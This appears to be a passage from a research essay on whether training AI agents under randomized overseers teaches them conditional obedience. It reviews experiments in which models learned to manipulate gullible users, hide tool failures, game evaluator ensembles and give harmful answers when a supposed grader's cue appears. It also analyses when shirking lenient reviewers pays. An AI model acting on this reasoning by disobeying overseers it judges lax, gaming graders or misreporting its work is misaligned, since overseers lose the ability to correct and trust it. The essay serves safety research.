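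*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes IAD, a method in which one part of the agent watches the partner and selects a "skill", and another part acts according to that skill. An extra reward encourages different skills to produce different actions. Leike and colleagues suggested almost the reverse, a penalty on actions that reveal whether a supervisor is present.

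The table compares these methods with population-trained agents. CooT's and PACE's scores are fractions of the score earned by an agent trained specifically for each partner. The other scores are game points, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method and kitchen | Score with held-out partners | Population-trained agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| CooT, average of five kitchens | 0.57 | 0.44 |
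| PACE, average of the same five kitchens | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| TALENTS, open kitchen | 842 | 470 |
| TALENTS, kitchen with strictly divided jobs | 57 | 79 |
| IAD, cramped kitchen | 173 | 138 |
| IAD, kitchen with strictly divided jobs | 44 | 37 |

Adapting helped most when the right action depended on the partner. In a kitchen where the cooks could work independently, CooT scored 0.62 and the best population-trained agent 0.63. In a kitchen with several recipes and little space, they scored 0.50 and 0.33. TALENTS did worse than the population-trained agent where the layout fixed each cook's job. The researchers suggest that TALENTS also learned the basic task less well there, because training with many ineffective partners gave it little reward.

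PACE's low score suggests that misidentifying a partner can be worse than not identifying it at all. An unfamiliar partner may not match any training partner, and PACE is likely to fail if it treats the new partner as one of them. But Wang and colleagues also suspect that training PACE's components together was unstable, so the score isn't clear evidence against explicit identification.

The population-trained agents in CooT's tests didn't necessarily treat every partner alike, because they had memory and could adapt during an episode. The tests therefore compare ways of adapting to a partner, and a high score for a population-trained agent isn't evidence that it ignored who its partner was.

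Most of the held-out partners were new individuals of the same kind as the training partners. Wang and colleagues drew training and test partners from the same initial pool, and Ahmad and colleagues generated both sets by the same procedure. The TALENTS paper acknowledges that its method generalizes only to partners who behave similarly to those in the training data. Similarly, a company that tested its coding agent on a new reviewer from the same team as the training reviewers would not learn how the agent behaves with a different kind of reviewer.

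Human players are a harder test than simulated partners. In a study with 36 participants, CooT earned the highest average score of four agents, and half the participants chose it as the best partner. TALENTS outscored a population-trained agent in a study that recruited 119 people. Both agents learned to adapt by training only with simulated partners, so an agent trained with simulated overseers might also adapt to real ones.

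### Randomizing arbitrary conventions

Randomization can also produce invariance. Agents that train with copies of themselves often settle on arbitrary conventions, such as always passing on the left, that fail with anyone else. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, propose a change to this kind of training. In each episode, Other-Play randomly relabels the game for one of the two players in a way that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. If *U* is the pair's average reward and φ is a random relabeling, training maximizes

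J(π) = E_φ [ U(π, φ(π)) ]

Suppose two players each pull one of five levers and score only if they pull the same one. Four identical levers pay 10 points and a red one pays 9. An agent trained with a copy of itself can learn to always pull the second of the identical levers and earn 10. But a separately trained agent may have learned to pull a different one, so the two would match only a quarter of the time and average 2.5 points. Other-Play shuffles the identical levers during training, which makes any fixed choice among them average 2.5. The red lever still earns 9, so the agent learns to pull it.

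This works because the agent can't find out how its partner's levers are labeled before it pulls one. If the two play many rounds and can see each other's choices, even this kind of randomization can reward adaptation. The agent and its partner could each start with one of the identical levers at random and, if they miss, choose at random between the two levers they just pulled until they match. They would miss 1.5 times on average and then earn 10 points per round, which beats always pulling the red lever in games of more than 15 rounds.

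Shuffling reviewers' names works the same way as shuffling the identical levers. But a reviewer's strictness is not an arbitrary label, so Other-Play gives no reason to expect an agent to ignore it.

Hu and colleagues tested their method, Other-Play, in the cooperative card game Hanabi and report that their agents played well with other AI agents and with people. But Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show that Other-Play can leave ties between incompatible strategies. For example, two players might try to choose the same one of two identical levers in each of two rounds. If they match in the first round, they could both stay with that lever or both switch. Either rule works if both players follow it, but they fail to match if one stays and the other switches. Treutlein and colleagues prove that adding a tie-breaking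 rule solves the problem as researchers had formulated it, but they point out that this kind of coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

Other-Play also requires the designer to specify which relabelings leave the game unchanged. For overseers, that means knowing which features of an overseer are unrelated to how that overseer scores. Even a job title, which may seem arbitrary, predicts strictness if senior engineers check more closely. The company would have to assign titles at random during training to make them uninformative.

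## How far the comparison with robots carries over to overseers

Randomizing overseers differs in several ways from randomizing physics or game partners. For example, a game partner reacts to the agent while the rules set how many points each move earns, but an overseer both reacts and decides what earns points. Some of these differences make an agent less likely to identify its overseer, while others make identification easier or its consequences worse.

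### Different means or different goals

Andrychowicz and colleagues used the same scoring rule for every block. The robot hand earned points for turning the block toward the target, gained 5 more for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping it. A heavier block required more force but didn't change the goal. A policy that identified the weight perfectly would just be more reliable at doing what its designers wanted.

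Some differences between overseers are like this. The strict and the unskilled reviewer both want to understand a code change, but only the unskilled one needs a plain-language explanation. An agent that notices this will adapt its explanation to the reviewer. Leniency is different because it changes which result earns points. The strict reviewer rewards the agent for undoing the edit, while the lenient one rewards it for saying that it has undone the edit.

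This difference doesn't make identification more or less likely, because the best policy depends on how much each action earns under each type, whether physics or a reviewer's standards cause the variation. But it does make identification more harmful, since an agent that adapts perfectly to each reviewer's standards may stop doing what the company wants. For a reward-seeking agent, the analogy with physics is uncomfortably close, because its goal is always points and reviewers are just different conditions under which to collect them.

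### When the evidence arrives

The robot hand received new information about 12 times a second, and its first few movements could reveal how heavy the block was. A language model often produces a whole answer before anyone reacts to it. The score arrives after the episode, so the model can't use it to work out who is judging the current answer.

This makes identification less likely, but the timing of the score matters less than it seems. The robot hand's policy didn't receive its reward as an input either, but it could identify the physics because its observations depended on the physics. A reviewer's comments can provide the same kind of evidence even if the score comes last. If the prompt contains a cue, such as a reviewer's writing style, the agent can still learn from scores that arrive after each episode. Over thousands of episodes, it can learn which behavior scores well when that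 cue appears.

But this can be harder to learn when the score comes only at the end. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to teach simulated students, each with one of two learning styles drawn at random. They argue that a single reward at the end of a conversation makes it hard for the model to learn which early questions were useful, and that training tends to settle on whatever suits the most common type of user. Their baseline model, trained with only the final reward, didn't learn to find out a student's style. They added a bonus for each turn that made a separate classifier more confident of the correct style. With one version of this bonus, an AI judge preferred the new model's personalization to the baseline's in 74% of comparisons.

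The baseline's failure isn't clear evidence about timing, though, because its reward model applied the same standard to both kinds of student. Learning a student's style would have done little to raise the baseline's reward, whenever that reward arrived. A better test would base rewards on each student's style and vary only their timing.

### How many types there are

The robot hand's simulator varied seven kinds of physical property, including size, mass, friction and gravity, over continuous ranges. Similar physics usually requires similar movements, so a policy can handle a friction value that was not in its training by doing something between what worked for higher and lower values. Overseers vary in many more ways, and even ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations. Some of these traits are social, such as how overseers respond to flattery or whether they dislike being contradicted.

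This makes it harder to identify an overseer's full type. But an agent deciding whether to undo an edit may need to know only whether this reviewer will check. It could learn a crude rule, such as "short, cheerful messages mean no checking", and apply it to people it doesn't fit. The effects of mistakes are also less gradual than with physics. If the hand slightly misjudges friction, it grips slightly too hard, but an agent that slightly overestimates a reviewer's leniency may switch from obeying to disobeying.

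### What a language model already knows

Unlike most robot policies, a language model begins reinforcement learning with some knowledge of different kinds of people and graders. This makes it more likely to work out who is overseeing it, since training only has to connect that knowledge to behavior. The same knowledge can also lead the model to beliefs about graders that are wrong or unsupported by anything in the current episode. OpenAI reports in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that its models sometimes reason about hidden graders and can be mistaken about what those graders reward.

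A model that knows about kinds of people may still be unable to work out which kind it is dealing with. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds. The 624 possible users differed in how they weighed departure time, duration, stops and price. After each round, the model saw which flight the user preferred. The researchers then fine-tuned some models on the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule, and others on the users' true choices.

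| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, no extra training | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B, no extra training | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no extra training | 45% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| The Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the untrained Gemma model learned almost nothing from the users' choices. These models are now old, but *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) still describes language models as unreliable at updating beliefs about a person and at choosing informative questions. Inferring numerical preferences from choices is probably harder than recognizing a careless reviewer from a careless message, so these results may understate how easily a model could identify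 an overseer.

The effect of training is more relevant to randomized overseers. The fine-tuned models also did better at recommending hotels and at a shopping task with real products, neither of which was in their training. A follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), found that the model trained on the Bayesian program's guesses relied partly on an internal estimate of the user's preferences when it made recommendations. A model that learns to infer what customers want might therefore apply the same skill to reviewers, even if its developer never varied the reviewers, but nobody tested this in these experiments.

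### Overseers who react, hide or change

The simulator set the block's weight at the start of each episode and kept it constant, but a reviewer may get tired, become suspicious or go off duty. An agent therefore has to keep updating its estimate of the reviewer, which makes accurate identification harder. Reviewers can also hide what kind of reviewer they are, for example if lenient and strict ones send the same standard messages. And a reviewer who catches the agent testing them can start checking everything, which makes testing less worthwhile.

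But the agent can also influence a reviewer who reacts. A robot can't change a block's weight, but an agent might persuade a reviewer to stop reading the code. Wan and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they gave their teaching model a bonus for making the classifier confident, whether or not it was right. The model did well with hands-on students and badly with those who preferred stories. The researchers think it was trying to make every student look like the hands-on type. In one conversation, the model insisted on a hands-on lesson even though the student had said they preferred stories.

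Similarly, Weis and colleagues' game partners reacted to the agent, so it could profit by shaping how they behaved. Overseers who react to the agent are therefore harder to identify in some ways, but identifying them is also more harmful, because the agent can use what it learns to weaken the oversight.

### What a mistake costs

When a robot hand misjudges friction, it may drop the block, and its engineers can see the failure. With overseers, the harm depends on which mistake the agent makes. If a conditionally compliant agent mistakes a lenient reviewer for a strict one, it undoes the edit and does no harm. If it mistakes a strict reviewer for a lenient one, it leaves the edit in place and the reviewer may catch it. The worst case for the company may be that the agent correctly identifies a lenient reviewer, because then it disobeys and nobody notices.

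A strict reviewer can't always repair the damage an agent has done. If the order was to stop deleting files or to shut down, a single wrong guess by the agent about who is overseeing it could leave the company without control when it most needs it. OpenAI points out that a model whose good behavior depends on believing it is monitored may misbehave whenever it wrongly believes it isn't. This difference makes identifying the overseer, accurately or not, more dangerous than identification in robotics, but doesn't affect how likely it is.

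### A case where the comparison holds

Suppose the coding agent and a reviewer exchange several rounds of comments before the reviewer scores the work. The company picks the reviewer at random and keeps the same one for the whole episode. Half of the reviewers are strict and ask to see test results in 70% of rounds, while the other half are lenient and ask in 30%. The rewards are the same as in the earlier worked example, where shirking earns the agent more reward on average if the probability that the reviewer is lenient is above 0.8.

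If the reviewer doesn't ask about tests in the first round, the probability that the reviewer is lenient rises to 0.7, and the agent should still comply. After two rounds without the question, the probability is about 0.84, and shirking earns about 1.06 points on average, compared with 1 for complying. The agent would therefore obey an order to undo the edit after one round but disobey it after two. The agent learns about its reviewer much as the robot hand learns a block's size while handling it, although the agent receives no score until the end.

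In *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in a similar setting, with users instead of reviewers. A larger model played 128 characters with 32 types of hidden preference, such as wanting practical advice or wanting someone to listen. Each conversation lasted up to eight rounds, and the larger model also scored how well the model being trained satisfied the character's hidden preference. With 100 new characters, the trained model succeeded in 64% of conversations. Models trained with two other methods succeeded in 55% and 39%.

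The result suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to satisfy preferences it isn't told about. But the model received a description of each character, and only the preference and a list of good and bad responses were hidden. In the example Wang and colleagues print, the character's background already states that she wants to talk about feeling worn down and doesn't want another list of things to do better. The model may have read some preferences from such descriptions without learning much from the conversation. The preferences also concerned the style of help, so the experiment didn't test obedience.

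### A case where it fails

Now suppose the agent submits a single answer to a grader it never sees, and nothing in the prompt depends on which grader the company has drawn. The posterior is then the same as the prior, and the agent's average reward for an answer *y* is

r̄(y) = Σ_k p(k) · r(y, k)

The best a policy can do is choose the answer with the highest average score across graders, so it treats every grader alike. The robot comparison fails here because the agent can't identify the graders, however much they vary. The table illustrates this with made-up scores for three possible answers.

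| Answer | Strict | Lenient | Unskilled | Average if all are equally common | Average if only a quarter are strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed, plain report | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Bug half fixed, polished report | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Bug not fixed, in a way that all three miss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent hasn't discovered the answer in the last row, whether it fixes the bug depends on the mix of graders. With fewer strict graders, the agent gives every grader the half-finished fix, including the strict ones. Once it discovers an answer that fools every grader, changing the mix no longer helps.

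Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw this happen with school mathematics problems. They rewarded a small model according to how confident four AI evaluators, including the model itself, were on average that its answers were correct. Its accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept climbing. The model had learned to use phrases and patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even when the answer was wrong. Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother than using one, but accuracy still collapsed.

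Picking one evaluator at random for each answer would give the same average reward as averaging all the evaluators' scores, so the AI would have the same incentive. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models made similar errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much similar errors reduce the value of extra judges. If *J* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent judges:

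J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, thirty to about 1.9, and no number of judges to more than 2. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share, because an answer that fools every judge gets the same scores as a good one, so detecting such an error requires some outside check. When Rentschler and Roberts used the model as its own sole evaluator, showing it the correct answer for just 1% of problems largely prevented the collapse.

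Training may not aim at the average score. Many developers first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained without information about who made each choice ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often an answer would be preferred to the others on average. Suppose an honest report is worth 10 to the strict reviewer and 5 to each of the other two, while a false report is worth 0 to the strict reviewer and 6 to each of the others. The honest report has the higher average value, 6.7 compared with 4, but the reward model ranks the false one higher because two of the three reviewers prefer it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that with more answers to choose from, this ranking can also reject an answer that would beat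 every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

The training algorithm can distort the average as well. GRPO, which Wang and colleagues modified, has a model attempt each task several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose one reviewer scores a whole group of attempts, and the scores depend only on whether the agent shirks. If the lenient reviewer scores shirking 0.05 points higher than not shirking and the strict reviewer scores it one point lower, the division makes the two differences equally large. If lenient reviewers scored two-thirds of the groups, training would then favor shirking, even though shirking lowers the average reward. Rentschler and Roberts left out the division because it biases training according to how hard each question is.

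An agent that treats all unseen graders alike may start telling them apart once it gets a cue. A company could supply that cue by accident. If strict reviewers handle the payment system and lenient ones handle the documentation, the agent can infer from the task who is likely to be judging.

### Predictions

The comparison with robots supports only a conditional claim about overseers. Training under random overseers teaches an agent to adapt its obedience to the overseer if disobeying some overseers earns more reward than obeying them, the agent can recognize those overseers before it has to act, and it sometimes tries disobeying during training. The table applies this claim to coding agents that are ordered to undo an edit. In every row except the one on audits, shirking earns slightly more reward than complying when the reviewer is lenient and much less when the reviewer is strict.

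If these predictions fail, the most likely reason is the language model's prior knowledge. Before any such training, a model might already defer less to reviewers who seem careless, or it might comply so consistently that it never discovers that shirking is rewarded. Researchers would therefore need to measure each model's compliance before training, and afterwards compare the model with a copy trained under a single reviewer.

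| Training setup | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Several rounds of comments before the order | The agent disobeys lenient reviewers more often than strict ones, and the gap is wider when the order comes later | Compliance is equal for both, or the gap is just as wide when the order comes first |
| One answer, no cues about the grader | Compliance is the same for every grader, and making lenient graders common enough lowers it for strict ones too | Compliance differs between graders, or doesn't respond to the mix |
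| One accurate cue in the prompt, with the score after the episode | The agent learns to disobey when the cue points to leniency | The agent learns this only if it also sees scores during the episode |
| Several rounds, with audits that make complying pay best under every reviewer | The agent adapts its explanations to the reviewer but obeys all reviewers equally | Training makes the agent less obedient to reviewers who seem lenient |
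| Several rounds, tested by replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one who at first writes the same way | The agent goes on disobeying until the new reviewer's comments reveal the change | The agent obeys the new reviewer from the start, or still disobeys after many strict comments |

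## Language-model experiments: training on feedback that differs by source

Several experiments bear on these predictions, although none used a coding agent with several reviewers. Researchers have trained language models on feedback from users who wanted different things, and with a scoring rule that changed when the prompt contained a particular cue. In both cases, the models learned to break their safety rules mainly where doing so earned reward.

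### Whether anyone has run the direct test

A direct test of overseer randomization would train a language model under randomly drawn overseers and then measure whether its behavior varies with the overseer, especially when it is being corrected. A search of papers published since June 2025 found no such experiment, but it was too brief to show that none exists and did not separately cover training with pools of judges, rubrics or reward models.

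A model trained with several judges may still have no individual judge to identify. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the confidence of four evaluators, so the same combined rule applied to every answer. Other developers use one judge throughout a training run. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model on scores from a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and another on scores from an 8-billion-parameter judge. The models reached rubric scores of 0.64 and 0.59, respectively. The judge stayed the same within each run, but the criteria varied because each science question had its own checklist.

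The larger judge took 10.7 times as long to produce its scores. Small judges could therefore make it practical to train a model under many judges, drawing one for each episode. To test whether the model identifies its judge, the researchers would also have to give it some cue about which one they had drawn.

### Users who reward bad advice

Training on user ratings comes closer to randomized oversight, because users reward different things and their messages reveal something about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small, now old model, on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers used the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom-rated sixteenth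 as bad ones.

They built four settings in which a bad reply could earn a good rating:

| Setting | What users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Replies that didn't mention the failure | Report the booking as done, or talk the user out of it |
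| Advice about trying something risky | Conversations in which they tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

The model already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but it learned the harmful behavior within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after training on such ratings.

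In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit, while the others preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, and the profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the gameable users' harmful habits while still giving the others appropriate advice. This happened even when only 2% of users were gameable, and the effect showed little sign of weakening as their share shrank.

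This is conditional compliance with a safety rule. The researchers never rewarded the model for classifying users, but it had to treat the two groups differently to earn the most reward. They didn't test whether it would accept corrections more readily from one group than the other, so the result covers only part of what a direct test would measure.

Having 2% of users be gameable is enough only if the cue that identifies them is very clear. Suppose encouraging a bad habit gains one point with a gameable user and loses one point with anyone else. Encouragement then raises the expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. The odds start at 1 to 49, so the cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The profiles probably met this condition easily, because the researchers had asked for gullibility in the profiles of gameable users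 and independence in all the others.

### Identifying users without being told they are gullible

A profile that calls someone gullible almost gives away how that person will rate the model. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with other cues, this time with equal numbers of gameable and other users:

| What distinguished gameable users | What happened |
|---|---|
| Favorite color in the profile (red for gameable users, blue for the rest) | The model learned the harmful behavior faster than with the gullibility cue |
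| No profile, but clear differences in what users wrote | It also learned faster than with the original profiles |
| No profile, and only slight differences in what users wrote | It struggled to tell users apart in one-turn conversations but had no trouble with two turns |
| Nothing in the opening message, which was the same for both groups | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the rest |

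The favorite color shows that a cue can be entirely arbitrary. A person's judgment can't be inferred from their favorite color alone, so the model could learn what the color meant only from the ratings.

Williams and colleagues suggest that the color worked faster because calling a user gullible may make a safety-trained model more cautious. The model would then try harmful replies less often and so take longer to learn that such replies get good ratings. A language model's prior knowledge of people can therefore slow this kind of learning as well as speed it up.

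The results for longer conversations fit the prediction that several rounds of comments help an agent identify its overseer. When the opening messages were identical, the model could use only the users' later replies to tell them apart. It often misjudged users, but it still behaved harmfully almost four times as often with gameable users as with others.

Such weak evidence would matter much less if gameable users were rare. A signal that is 3.75 times as common among gameable users (75% versus 20%) would raise the probability that a user is gameable from 2% to only about 7%. With the payoffs above, the model should then give everyone sound advice. Williams and colleagues also expected the rates to depend on the share of gameable users, but they report these cue experiments only for an even mix.

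They also note that paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about them. But a rater who converses with the model before rating it can reveal what they like during the conversation. A reviewer who exchanges comments with a coding agent can reveal their preferences in the same way.

### Safety data and a second judge

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behavior by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though the models scored better on tests of toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

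The general tests were weak because they contained few users who resembled the ones the model had learned to target, so they rarely triggered the harmful behavior. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on them as it had before training. AI judges could recognize the overt harm in the therapy conversations, but only when the researchers showed them conversations like those used in training.

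The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training, which amounts to adding another overseer. They tried versions of the filter that used a simple instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, or rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The judge often let this through, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the failed tool calls and had listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

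The filter recognized harm better in the therapy and political settings, where it removed much of the problematic material. But the model still learned to behave harmfully after training only on borderline conversations that the judge had considered harmless. A second overseer therefore helped only partly, whether it missed the new behavior or caught most of the old one.

The models' written reasoning could also mislead a monitor. Williams and colleagues trained a model, without written reasoning, on a mix of users of whom 10% were gameable. When they then let it reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They suspect that it had begun to justify its own decisions with the excuses it had learned to give users.

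### A scoring rule that depends on the wording

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a single AI judge but changed how its scores counted depending on a cue in the request's wording. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on ordinary, borderline and harmful requests, each written once in plain wording and once as a math problem. The judge scored how fully the reply delivered what the user wanted. The researchers reversed the sign of the score for harmful requests in plain wording but not for the same requests written as math problems, so the model earned a higher reward by refusing the plain version and answering the math version.

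Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 8% of the math versions of 313 test requests that were not in the training data. After 60 steps, it did so for 82% and still refused nearly all of the plain versions. The behavior spread somewhat to requests rewritten as programming tasks, but barely to requests written as story scenes or introduced with the word "hypothetically".

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the math versions of harmful requests with harmless ones and changed nothing else. They ran it on models with extra character training, whose rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero to only about 8%. Most of the increase in the main experiment therefore came from rewarding harmful answers when the cue was present, rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

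The score arrived only after the model answered, so the result fits the prediction that a model can learn from an accurate cue in the prompt without seeing a score during the episode. But the wording of a request can indicate the scoring rule without revealing who is judging. Khursheed and colleagues also call the setup very contrived. They deliberately rewarded the harmful behavior, and the cue appeared in half of the training prompts. A developer whose reviewers differ by accident would give the model a weaker and rarer incentive.

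### Users who claim to be graders

In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues made the cue a claim about the overseer. Half of the requests began with a paragraph in which the user claimed to be John, one of the graders on the model's training run. The user said he gave low scores to cautious or partial answers, and asked the model not to report the conversation to OpenAI. Harmful answers earned reward only when the request included this paragraph.

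Before training, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without John's paragraph. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them with the paragraph and to fewer than 1% without it. This result comes from one training run of one model, but the difference is far too large to be explained by the choice of test requests.

The result also shows that a model can learn to give harmful answers even if it had seemed never to give them. An agent can't learn to shirk if it never tries shirking, but training gave this model many chances to try. Each step included 16 harmful requests with John's paragraph, and the model responded to each one 16 times, which makes 38,400 responses over 150 steps. Even something it did only once in 10,000 responses would be likely to occur a few times, and reward could then make it more common. The borderline requests may have helped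 too, because the judge rewarded full answers to them, and learning to give those could have made the model more likely to answer harmful requests.

Midway through training, the model also gave harmful answers to as many as a third of the requests without John's paragraph, but that share later fell. The model seems to have become more willing to answer harmful requests in general before it learned to do so only for the supposed grader. Testing midway through would have shown the model becoming unsafe with everyone, but by the end of training it would have looked almost perfectly safe in any test that left out the paragraph.

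Khursheed and colleagues then varied the paragraph. This was a simple version of a test that changes what a model believes about its overseer. The harmful behavior carried over to similar claims, including a paraphrase that described the user's role without calling them a grader. It carried over less to versions where the user denied being a grader. The model was therefore responding to more than the exact words from training.

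The reasoning before 94% of the model's harmful answers also cited the grader's claimed preference for full answers as a reason to answer, and the reasoning before 22% mentioned that the conversation might be a test, according to another AI model's labels. These figures suggest that the model used what it had read about the overseer, although the paragraph stated John's preferences explicitly and left little to infer. Inferring a reviewer's leniency from a few casual comments would be harder.

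### Rules that tell a model to ignore the cue

Developers can also train a model on written principles for how it should behave, which Khursheed and colleagues call character training. Before the math experiment, they did this with several copies of gpt-oss-20b, using documents about the principles, example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked whether replies followed the principles.

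Several of the principles required the model to behave consistently across situations. One required it to behave the same way whether or not it believed it was being observed. Another prohibited it from gaming evaluations. Under the rule on harm, a harmful request stays harmful however the user phrases it, which contradicts what the math experiment rewarded.

Character training slowed the change but didn't prevent it. In some runs, the researchers also had the judge that checked the principles score all the prompts other than the math versions of harmful requests. The table gives the share of those math versions that the models answered harmfully:

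| Model | Scoring of the other prompts | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Helpfulness, with plain harmful requests reversed | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained models | The same | At most 1.4% | 51–71% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained models | Following the principles | At most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

The rule against harm doesn't seem to explain the slower change. The researchers trained another model on the same principles without that rule, and after 60 steps it gave harmful answers to 59% of the math versions, a rate similar to that of the models with the rule. Reminding the trained models of their principles at test time lowered the rates in nearly every case, but most of the effect remained.

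After 120 steps, the character-trained models still referred to their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers they argued that the rules didn't cover the request, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. Training that rewards exceptions to a rule can thus teach a model to interpret the rule narrowly. A coding agent with a rule to obey every reviewer might likewise learn to treat a lenient reviewer's order as a suggestion.

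### Rewarding good behavior across many topics

Reinforcement learning can also teach good behavior that carries over to new situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe an experiment at OpenAI with fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm, and corrigibility. A language model generated difficult conversations, each based on a description of one trait and one of twelve subject areas. Each conversation came with a list of what a good reply should do.

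The researchers replaced 5% of a model's ordinary training data with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on the same amount of data, all of it ordinary. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61, with gains on all seven traits tested, including corrigibility. The new model also did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers hadn't built for this purpose. Across all 53, the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

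A model that received such conversations only about health improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. In another comparison, Jagadeesh and colleagues further trained models to give bad medical answers, and the model with beneficial-trait training lost less of its good behavior than the baseline did. They say more work is needed to find out why.

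These results are encouraging for a developer who wants an agent to accept correction in situations that training didn't cover. But the conversations varied by trait and subject, so the results don't show whether the model accepts correction equally from different types of overseer. An average score can also hide a rare exception. If one overseer in fifty is careless, an agent that defies only that one still obeys 98% of the time. The model that targeted 2% of users likewise looked normal on general tests.

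Scores on different alignment tests also tend to be only weakly correlated. Across a range of OpenAI models, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.11 between pairs of tests. The tests have something in common, but a good result on one is a poor guide to the result on another. A developer who wants to know whether an agent obeys lenient reviewers has to test that directly.

Khursheed and colleagues found less transfer when other parts of training rewarded the opposite behavior. They trained models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating, and filled about a quarter of the training text with questions about the principles, including the one against gaming evaluations. These models cheated no less on coding tests than models trained with ordinary chat in place of the questions. On short written tasks, however, they cheated in about 25% of cases, compared with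 37% for the models trained with chat.

Good behavior in the added questions thus spread to similar tasks, but not to coding, where cheating was still rewarded. The ordinary data in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment probably conflicted much less with the beneficial traits. General corrigibility training may help when the coding agent's reviewers reward compliance or are indifferent to it, but much less when lenient reviewers keep rewarding disobedience.

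### Rewarding the same response to every overseer

Randomization alone does not remove the incentive to adapt to the overseer. Consistency training targets that incentive directly by training a model to respond the same way when an irrelevant cue changes. A trainer could give the coding agent the same order to undo an edit twice, once in a message that looks strict and once in one that looks lenient, and penalize any difference in how often it obeys. Like the penalty that Leike and colleagues suggested, this penalty would have to exclude the agent's explanations.

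Let *a* be the probability that the agent shirks after a lenient-looking message, and *b* the probability that it shirks after a strict-looking one. Training then maximizes

J(π) − λ · |a − b|

where *J* is the usual average reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier worked example, half of the overseers were lenient, and the message matched the overseer's type 90% of the time. The average reward there is

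J(π) = 1 + 0.0625a − 0.4375b

Without a penalty, the best policy is to shirk only after lenient-looking messages, which earns 1.0625. If λ is above 0.0625, complying with everyone is better. A small penalty is enough because the agent gains little by adapting.

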